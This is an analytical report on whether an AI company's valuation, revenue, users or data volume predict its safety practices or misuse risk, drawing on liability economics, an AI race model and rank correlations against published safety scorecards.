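# Whether an AI company's size or data volume predicts its safety or misuse risk

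## What would it mean for size or data volume to predict risk?

People often judge how risky an artificial intelligence (AI) company is by its size or the volume of data it holds. Some expect a company worth a trillion dollars to be careful, because it has a reputation to lose and can afford a large safety staff. Others expect it to be dangerous, because it has the most powerful systems and the most customers. Companies that gather a lot of data raise similar suspicions, and laws that apply only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power are based on a related idea. Whether any of these views is right depends on what "size", "data" and "risk" mean, since each word can refer to several things.

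The companies discussed here mostly build large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). All three are frontier developers, meaning they train models that are among the most capable of the day.

### Measures of size

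An AI company's size can mean its valuation, its revenue, its number of staff or its number of users. Valuation is what investors think the company is worth, which is the share price times the number of shares if it is listed, or the price implied by its latest funding round if it is private. Revenue is what its customers pay over a period. Specialists often prefer to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Training compute is measured per model, so anyone comparing companies has to pick one model from each, usually the largest.

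These measures rank companies in different orders. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), although the two have historically calculated revenue differently. But OpenAI has far more users. The research firm Sensor Tower, cited in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. This is largely because the companies have different kinds of customers. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, credits Anthropic with 55% of business spending on direct access to language models, while ChatGPT still dominates among consumers.

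Valuation is the most quoted measure of size and the least steady. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI's latest private valuation target was $1.25 trillion. Yet a week after the listing, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion "on its traded shares", just below OpenAI. The share price had only fallen to about $82, so most of the $300 billion difference between the two Anthropic valuations probably comes from which shares each calculation counts. By December 1 the price had passed $110, which implies a valuation of about $2 trillion using the larger share count.

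Pejic attributes that jump to Anthropic's entry into a large-company share index and to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. Joining an index has no bearing on how safely a company works. A model's ability to break encryption does bear on risk, but investors paid more for the shares. Private valuations can be even less reliable. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, reported valuations of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI in July, when almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares.

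A company's revenue can grow several times over while the staff who might test and monitor its models grow much more slowly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue per employee over the previous twelve months at more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

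Companies' commitments to spend on computing are also a poor measure of the training compute of any model that exists today, because they cover future spending and the machines will serve customers as well as train models. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion.

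### Two meanings of data volume

"Data volume" can mean the amount of text that a developer uses to train a model. Developers count this text in tokens, each a word or piece of a word. A large model learns from trillions of tokens from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. "Data volume" can also mean the amount of personal data, such as names, messages, photographs, locations and habits, that a company collects from its users or the public.

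A company can have a lot of training text and little personal data, or the reverse. A start-up may train a model on trillions of tokens before it has any customers, while an advertising firm may hold detailed records on a billion people and train no language model. The two kinds of data also carry different risks. Training text shapes what a model knows and can do, which might include something harmful. Personal data can leak or help someone spy on the people it describes, even if the company's models are harmless or it has none.

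Training data and personal data overlap somewhat, since web text contains personal details and a company may train on its users' conversations. But the number of tokens is a bad guide to privacy, because a million tokens of medical notes contain far more private information than a million tokens of tax law.

### Four outcomes

"Risk" is a less precise term than "size" or "data volume". People often use it for four different outcomes, and a measure of size might predict one of them but not the others.

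Safety practices are what a company does to prevent harm. It may test models for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders check the results, or publish a safety framework, which sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Company scorecards grade these practices.

Capability is what a company's models can do. Some harms require capability, but it is not itself a harm. It doesn't necessarily follow the other measures closely. Parekh notes that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tie at about 174 on an index by the research group Epoch AI, although the two companies differ in revenue and users.

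Misuse occurs when a person or organisation uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to commit fraud or break into a computer network. It differs from a failure of the system itself, such as a driverless car misreading a junction.

Recorded harm consists of incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down, where an incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The number of incidents depends heavily on exposure, the amount of use over which harm could occur. Suppose a service with a billion users has 100 incidents in a year and a service with ten million users has ten. The large service has ten times as many incidents, but its rate is one per ten million users, compared with one per million at the small service. Ranking the two companies by count would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by rate.

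### How harm comes about

For misuse to cause harm, a model must be able to do something harmful, someone must have access to it, that person must want to do harm, the safeguards must fail to stop them, and there must be people whom the harm can reach. Safeguards include trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring of use. Size could affect most of these conditions, though a different kind of size matters for each.

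| Link in the chain | How size or data volume could touch it | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Training compute and training tokens, and the money that buys them | Raises it |
| Who can reach the model | Number of users, though the manner of release matters as much | Raises it |
| What safeguards stand in the way | Revenue and staff, if the company spends them on safeguards | Lowers it |
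| Who wants to do harm | Hardly at all, except that a famous product may attract more attempts | Small |
| How many people the harm can reach | Number of users, and the amount of personal data held | Raises it |

The table has no row for valuation because valuation can affect risk only through what the money buys, and two companies with the same valuation can buy very different things.

How a company provides access to its model can affect misuse risk more than the company's size does. If it offers the model only through its own service, it can watch for abuse and close accounts. If it releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, and the company cannot cut off someone who is running their own copy. A small company can release an open-weight model as easily as a large one.

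The links multiply, so a strong link can offset a weak one. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a large company's model for fraud and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so 10 get through. If 100 people try the same with a small company's model and its safeguards stop 80%, 20 get through, twice as many. But if the large company's safeguards were slightly worse and stopped 97%, 30 would get through, more than at the small company. In practice, the links also affect one another, since a more capable model may draw more people who want to abuse it.

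Size could strongly affect several links in the chain and still show no overall relation to harm, because some of the effects raise risk and others lower it. For accidents, the chain is shorter because nobody has to intend harm, and the amount of use matters more directly.

### Prediction, causation and confounding

Valuation and data volume attract attention because they are easy to find, and they serve as proxies for things that are harder to measure. Valuation would be a useful proxy for a company's safety practices if knowing it helped us guess those practices more accurately, even if we didn't know why. Car insurers, for example, charge young drivers more because age predicts accidents, and they don't need to know why it does to set a price.

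Whether size causes risk or is only correlated with it matters to anyone trying to reduce that risk. Breaking up a large company might reduce the danger if size is the cause, but if the cause is something else that large companies tend to have, the resulting smaller companies could be as dangerous as the original.

That "something else" is a confounder, a third factor that affects both of the things being compared. Time is an obvious candidate in AI. Newer models generally take more compute to train than older ones, and their developers have also had longer to learn how to train a model to refuse harmful requests. A comparison that pooled models from several years might therefore find that models trained with more compute behave more safely, even if compute contributed nothing to their safety. Comparing only models from the same year would remove much of the problem. The type of customer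 could also be a confounder, because a company that sells mainly to businesses may have fewer users and also face buyers who insist on security checks.

A proxy that is linked to risk only through a confounder can still predict risk, but only while the confounder continues to affect both. An insurer can recheck its figures against millions of drivers each year, but anyone judging AI companies has far fewer cases to go on.

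### Rank correlation and the small-sample problem

The usual way to check whether larger companies are safer is to rank them by size and by some outcome, then calculate the rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orderings agree. It ranges from 1, when the orderings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no relation. Using ranks keeps very large companies from dominating the result, because a company worth a hundred times as much as the next one down still ranks only one place above it.

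The standard version is Spearman's coefficient, which SaskOER's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* defines as

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out. Here are four imaginary companies:

| Company | Rank by valuation | Rank by safety practices | d | d² |
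|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With n = 4 the bottom of the fraction is 4 × 15 = 60, so the coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. (When companies tie, analysts give each the average of the places they share and calculate an ordinary correlation on the ranks.)

With only four companies, chance alone would produce a coefficient of 0.8 or more one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders give a result that high. A significance test calculates how often chance would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero if the two rankings were unrelated. By convention, researchers want that probability to be no more than 5%, counting both directions, since size might go with more risk or with less. Four companies can never meet that standard, because perfect agreement and perfect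 reversal each have a 1 in 24 chance, which together makes about 8%.

The Spearman coefficient needed for statistical significance falls slowly as the number of companies increases. It is about 0.7 for nine companies and 0.5 for sixteen, which is precise enough for practical purposes. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives 0.700 and 0.503, the University of Washington gives 0.700 and 0.507, and The Island Geographer's *Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Significance Table* (2018) gives 0.683 and 0.503.

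If the true correlation between size and safety practices were 0.5, which would be strong enough to matter, most samples of nine companies would still fall short of the 0.7 threshold. A result that fails the test is therefore weak evidence that no relation exists. A single company can also change the result a lot. If nine companies ranked in the same order on size and safety, moving the largest from first to last on safety, and the other eight up one place each, would lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.4.

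Researchers can just as easily mistake chance for a real relationship. Five measures of size and four outcomes make twenty possible pairings. Even if size is unrelated to every outcome, about one pairing will, on average, pass the 5% significance test by chance, so testing all twenty and reporting only the strongest result provides little evidence that size predicts risk. Researchers also can't simply gather a larger sample, because only a small number of companies train frontier models.

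## Why might a large company be safer, or more dangerous, than a small one?

There are too few frontier AI developers for a correlation between size and safety to be strong evidence, so it helps to ask why size would affect safety. Economists have studied that question for decades in factories, airlines and chemical plants, where there are many more companies and accidents to compare. Some of their arguments suggest that large companies are safer, and others that they are more dangerous.

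### Money for safety work

Much safety work has a fixed cost, which a large company can bear more easily. Suppose testing a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities costs $20 million, however many people use it. That is 2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company can also hire specialists whom the smaller one couldn't keep busy.

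Workplace deaths are one test of this argument. Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, expected small firms to be more dangerous, partly because of fixed costs and partly because small firms pay lower fines and save little on insurance when they prevent injuries. In *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), they analysed 17,481 deaths that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, investigated between 1992 and 2001. They distinguished the size of the firm from the size of the establishment, the single site where the person worked. The table gives the study's annual death rates per 100,000 workers in manufacturing, excluding logging, which is unusually deadly and consists mostly of tiny firms.

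| Workers in the firm | Death rate at all the firm's sites | Death rate at sites with 1–19 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20–49 | 2.6 | 21.7 |
| 50–99 | 3.1 | 25.3 |
| 100–249 | 2.9 | 22.6 |
| 250–499 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| 500–999 | 2.5 | 21.4 |
| 1,000 or more | 1.4 | 8.2 |

Overall, site size mattered much more than firm size. Large firms look safer in the middle column, but they also tend to have large sites, which are generally less dangerous than small ones. Among sites with fewer than 20 workers, the smallest firms had the lowest death rate, and firms with 20 to 999 workers had rates four to eight times as high. Those higher rates are based on few deaths. Even with logging included, the small sites of these mid-sized firms accounted for only 243 of manufacturing's 3,880 deaths. At sites with more than 100 workers, the order reversed, and the smallest firms had the highest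 death rate.

Mendeloff and colleagues found this puzzling and suggest that an owner who works on site may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager does, though they call the idea speculative. One of them, Christopher Nelson, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Safety Seen in Small Numbers*, that managing several locations can distract a growing business from safety. If he is right, the risky period comes after a company outgrows its founders' personal supervision and before it builds a proper safety department. The study can't show whether a company with 100,000 employees is safer than one with 1,000, because its top category includes both.

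### Profits, reputation and scrutiny

A company that can afford safety work may still not do it. Passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance, so an airline that is short of money could cut back on it without immediately losing customers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines do this, using data on 35 large US carriers from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the previous year. She adjusted for the number and length of flights and for the general improvement in aviation safety over time.

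Among airlines, higher profits went with fewer accidents. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with an accident rate about 7% lower, equivalent to a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. That estimate narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This makes it less likely that the link exists simply because good managers both make money and prevent accidents.

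The link between profit and accidents seemed strongest among the smaller carriers, and Rose found no clear link among the largest, but there were too few accidents to establish that the groups differed. Reports of less serious incidents from 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986 did show a difference. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4–8% fewer reports at small carriers but slightly more at large ones, though airlines may differ in how readily they report such incidents. At a margin of zero, neither small nor large carriers had a clearly different accident rate from medium-sized ones, so these data give little sign that size alone made an airline safer.

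Rose suggests, as one possible explanation, that the effect may be weaker at large airlines because the aviation regulator supervises them more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut corners. Workplace regulators also concentrate on larger operations, and OSHA exempts workplaces with fewer than 11 workers from its routine inspections. But this scrutiny requires inspectors who know what to look for. In an industry without them, a large company would get more press attention than a small one, but perhaps little other additional scrutiny.

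Research on a later period complicates Rose's result. Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU's summary of his work, airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal, and each 10% deviation from that goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If that holds elsewhere, a company with heavy losses is not necessarily more dangerous than one close to meeting its forecast. Neither study used valuation, which can be a poor guide to profit. Anthropic, for example, was still making losses when investors valued it at over $1 trillion.

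Reputation could also make large companies careful, since a well-known company has more future sales to lose in a scandal. This works only if customers learn about the harm, trace it to the company and can switch to a competitor. It works less well when the victims aren't customers, such as people who lose their savings to a fraudster using an AI model, because they have no business to take elsewhere.

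### Assets that a court could take

The most developed argument that large companies are safer comes from the economics of liability. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, so that no court can make it pay in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens a firm's reason to take care. A firm with $30,000 in assets loses $30,000 whether it causes $30,000 or $100,000 of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional $70,000.

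In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which reduces the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. An accident causes harm *L*, and the firm has assets *y*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

$$x + p(x)L$$

A firm that must pay for any accident it causes, and that cares only about its average costs, minimises the same expression as long as its assets cover the harm. If they don't, it minimises this instead:

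$$x + p(x)y$$

A firm spends too little on care when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. As its assets grow, it spends more on care, until its assets equal that harm.

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The measure is worth buying for society because it prevents an expected loss of 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. A firm with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, so the measure cuts its expected liability by just $10 million a year, and the firm doesn't buy it. A firm with $500 billion would have to pay for the whole harm, so it saves the full $100 million and buys the measure. Any firm with more than $5 billion would also buy it, because 1% of $5 billion is $50 million, and extra wealth above that level doesn't change the decision.

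Now suppose the possible harm is $10 trillion. The measure is worth $100 billion a year to society, but the firm with $500 billion can lose only what it has, so the measure saves it only $5 billion a year. The firm would still buy the measure at $50 million a year, but it would refuse an equally effective one at $20 billion, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost. For harm on that scale, the large firm is judgment-proof too, and so are Anthropic and OpenAI, even at their latest valuations. Those valuations may also overstate what victims could collect, since they depend largely on expected future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out.

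The legal rule also affects how wealthy a firm must be before it takes care. The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so buying the measure frees it from liability. A firm that doesn't buy it faces a 2% chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $50 million for a firm with $2.5 billion. The threshold is therefore $2.5 billion, half that under strict liability. Shavell likewise found that firms start to take proper care at lower asset levels under negligence. Both results assume that courts would hold the developer liable. If someone misuses a model and the courts blame only that person, the developer's assets aren't at risk and give it no reason to take care.

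Insurance could help, but small firms have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the firm with $30,000 would never have to bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can check how careful a firm is and price the policy to match. Otherwise the firm no longer risks even its own assets and may take less care than before. A government could also require a minimum level of assets, but this can keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

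Economists disagree about whether poorer firms always take less care. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, discuss T. Randolph Beard's argument that they may take more. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, it would also wipe out any money the firm had saved by skimping on safety, so a dollar spent on care effectively costs the firm slightly less than a dollar. Van 't Veld and colleagues reply that sensible owners would pay out that spare money as dividends, so a dollar spent on care would cost them the full dollar. The dispute matters little for rare disasters, because if the yearly chance of an accident is 2%, the discount Beard describes is about two cents on the dollar.

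### Moving risky work to small companies

A wealthy company facing large liability claims can respond by handing its most dangerous work to a small company with few assets. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), Allied Chemical did this in 1973 with the pesticide Kepone, subcontracting production to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it, because by then the firm was worth $32.

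Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the US economy. They focused on hazards such as exposure to carcinogens, where workers may fall ill decades later. The delay gives a firm time to shed the dangerous work or close before anyone sues. Using data on small firms entering different industries between 1967 and 1980, they linked the stricter liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. This evidence is indirect, because a count of new firms doesn't show why each one was founded.

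Oil shipping is another example. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that companies with just one ship owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. A 1990 US law effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills, and some shippers prepared to split up their fleets so that a claim over one ship couldn't reach the others. But most of that period came before the law, so these figures don't show how much of the increase it caused.

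In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills between 1987 and 1995 in US states that imposed strict liability on polluters and states that didn't. Strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that firms were leaving riskier processes to smaller companies. Another version of the paper adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so existing small firms may have taken on more of the dangerous work. Both versions use state totals, which can't show what any individual firm did.

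Large firms may pass dangerous work to small ones, which makes any link between size and safety harder to interpret. If that is why small firms have more accidents, the large firms are partly responsible for the small firms' record. An AI company could do something similar by putting a risky product in a thinly funded subsidiary, or by licensing its model to a start-up that sells it for uses the company would rather not be associated with. Anyone who judged the product by the parent company's valuation would greatly overestimate the assets at stake.

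### Reach, power and small penalties

A large company may be more dangerous than a small one because its mistakes affect more people, even when each user faces the same risk. If hospitals, banks and government offices all rely on its model, one flaw can also disrupt all of them at once, whereas if they were spread across a hundred rival models, a flaw in one would leave most of them working.

Large companies also have more political influence. They can pay for lobbyists and threaten to move jobs elsewhere, and governments that depend on their products may hesitate to punish them. They could use this influence to weaken safety rules, or to support strict rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. If a few executives control systems that everyone else depends on, that concentration of power is a risk even if the systems never malfunction.

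Market power may make a company safer, because a company with few competitors tends to be wealthier and so has more to lose in court. Van 't Veld and colleagues concluded that market power never fully solves the judgment-proof problem. In their model, a monopolist always either takes too little care or charges too high a price.

Critics also argue that penalties are too small for large companies to notice. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $185 million a day, enough to cover a $100 million fine in about 13 hours. Yet a company that cares only about profit should still spend $50 million to avoid a $100 million fine, however rich it is. The argument holds if senior managers ignore sums that are small relative to total revenue, which is plausible in a fast-growing company. If fines are lower than the harm they punish, large companies have too little reason to take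 care, but so do small ones.

### Position in a race

Competition can also pressure companies to take risks, and the pressure may depend more on how close their rivals are than on company size. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the result is a disaster for everyone.

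Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on "enmity", *e*. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it gains a slightly better chance of winning, but it also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance. With *n* teams, this happens when each team's level of safety is

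$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. The next table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

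Halving enmity would reduce the 60% figure to 20%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it slightly when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Knowledge of capability is dangerous because a team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads but a rival is close behind.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a leader with a capability of 2.0 and a rival at 1.9 has to limit its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead. A much weaker leader, with a capability of 1.2 and a rival at 0.2, can take every precaution. The case of public capabilities is probably the closest to today's AI industry, where companies publish test scores and outsiders rank them. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI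 recently tied on Epoch AI's index, and in the model a tie would reduce the winner's safety level to zero.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no term for company size. Size could matter indirectly, because money might buy a larger lead or mergers might leave fewer teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. In the model, a trillion-dollar company with an equally advanced rival would take less care than a small one with a long lead. A company that weakened its safety pledges because a competitor had caught up would be behaving as the model predicts.

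But the model is purely theoretical, and it exaggerates the pressure on real companies. It assumes the race has a single prize, whereas companies compete for customers year after year. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, though in practice they may also help a company win business customers who want reliable products.

### Why theory alone does not settle the answer

Even if every argument above is correct, their combined effect depends on numbers that can't be derived from theory. Suppose a small AI company has $1 billion in assets and a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion harm. The $50 million measure would halve that chance, saving the company only $10 million a year, so the company doesn't buy it and the expected harm remains $20 million a year.

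A company with ten times the assets and ten times the users could cause a $10 billion harm. The same safety measure would save this company $100 million a year, so it buys the measure. With this extra care, its yearly chance of an accident is 1%, half the small company's. Its expected harm is still $100 million a year, five times the small company's $20 million, but because that harm is spread over ten times as many users, the expected harm per user is half as large.

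Now suppose a close rival appears, and installing the measure would delay the large company's next model and cost it $60 million a year in lost sales. The total cost of the measure rises to $110 million, which is more than it saves, so the company drops it. The company's expected harm doubles to $200 million a year even though its size hasn't changed, and its service is no safer per user than the small company's.

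## Do larger AI companies follow better safety practices?

Economic theory gives reasons for large companies to be more careful than small ones, and reasons for them to be less careful. Three groups of researchers have scored AI developers on their practices, or at least on what the developers publish about them. None of the groups set out to test the effect of size, but the companies they scored differ enough in size to allow a rough comparison.

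### The three scorecards

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether 16 companies kept promises they made to the US government in 2023 or, in Apple's case, 2024. The eight promises covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting trained models from theft and reporting on risks. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies published by the end of 2024. Two people scored each company separately. They agreed on 76% of the judgements, and the whole team discussed the rest. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

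The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine developers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 2026 on 37 indicators, including outside testing before release, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. Not every expert graded every area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

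*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. This is the least direct measure of safety practices, because many of the indicators concern things like water use or the cost of training. The more relevant indicators show that only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their main model's risks before releasing it and published the results at release.

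| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 |
| IBM | – | 95 |
| Writer | – | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | – | 66 |
| Amazon | – | 39 |
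| Midjourney | – | 14 |

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, Mistral is French and AI21 Labs is Israeli. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, Writer sells AI tools to businesses, and Midjourney makes an image generator.

### A worked rank correlation

Wang and colleagues scored the most companies, so their study is the best test of whether valuation predicts safety practices. The correlation below is this report's own calculation. It uses approximate valuations for the end of 2024, based on stock-market value for the ten listed companies and the latest known funding round for the six private ones. A few of the private figures were out of date by then. Stability AI's dates from 2022, and Inflection's from 2023, before Microsoft hired most of its staff. But the correlation depends only on how the companies rank by valuation, and those two would probably be near the bottom anyway.

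| Company | Valuation | Rank by valuation | Score | Rank by score | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $3.8 trillion | 1 | 13% | 16 | −15 | 225 |
| Nvidia | $3.3 trillion | 2 | 50% | 8.5 | −6.5 | 42.25 |
| Microsoft | $3.1 trillion | 3 | 73% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Google | $2.3 trillion | 4.5 | 77% | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Amazon | $2.3 trillion | 4.5 | 67% | 5.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | $1.5 trillion | 6 | 67% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
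| Salesforce | $320 billion | 7 | 50% | 8.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| IBM | $200 billion | 8 | 53% | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Adobe | $190 billion | 9 | 37% | 14 | −5 | 25 |
| Palantir | $170 billion | 10 | 47% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | $157 billion | 11 | 83% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Anthropic | $18 billion | 12 | 80% | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Scale AI | $14 billion | 13 | 40% | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Cohere | $5.5 billion | 14 | 43% | 11 | 3 | 9 |
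| Inflection | $4 billion | 15 | 37% | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Stability AI | $1 billion | 16 | 37% | 14 | 2 | 4 |

Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI tie for places 13 to 15, so each gets 14. The squared differences add up to 515, and Spearman's formula gives

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \times 515}{16 \times 255} = 1 - \frac{3090}{4080} \approx 0.24$$

An ordinary correlation on the ranks, which handles ties more exactly, also gives 0.24. The more valuable companies did slightly better, but with sixteen companies the coefficient would have to reach 0.50 to be statistically significant. If valuation and safety practices were unrelated, a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

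Apple accounts for 225 of the 515. Leaving it out and re-ranking the other fifteen companies reduces the total to 275 and raises the coefficient to 0.51, just under the threshold of about 0.52 for that number of companies. One reason to leave Apple out is that it made its promises ten months after the previous group of companies and had only five months to act on them before the scoring ended. But removing a company after seeing that it weakens a pattern can create a false one. Apple should also do well if wealth and a valuable reputation make companies careful, which is another reason to keep it in.

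OpenAI and Anthropic also lower the correlation, because they had the best scores but ranked only 11th and 12th by valuation. Without these two and Apple, the coefficient for the remaining thirteen companies is 0.82. Valuation therefore predicted the scores of most companies on the list well, but it predicted scores that were far too low for the two that specialise in frontier models. Based on valuations at the end of 2024, for example, Adobe would have been expected to have better safety practices than Anthropic.

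Four of the 30 indicators concern marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Companies that made no sound or image models got full marks on these four, but this flaw in the scoring matters little. Without those indicators, Apple is still last and the correlation is 0.22.

### Why the scorecards give different answers

The same calculation is possible for the other two scorecards, using approximate valuations from the time of each. DeepSeek and Midjourney have to be left out because they have no clear market valuation.

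| Scorecard | Companies | Rank correlation with valuation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, end of 2024 | 16 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| The same, without Apple | 15 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 11 | −0.16 | 0.62 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

For July 2026, the order by valuation, from highest to lowest, was Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI, with Z.ai and Mistral tied for last. For December 2025, it was Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, then Anthropic and Alibaba tied, followed by IBM, xAI, Mistral, Writer and AI21 Labs.

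The correlation for July 2026 depends on how xAI is valued, because it merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, earlier that year. The table uses about $250 billion, the value of xAI alone in the merger. But for Google, the table uses the value of its whole parent company. Treating xAI the same way would put it near the top by valuation and lower the correlation to about 0.35.

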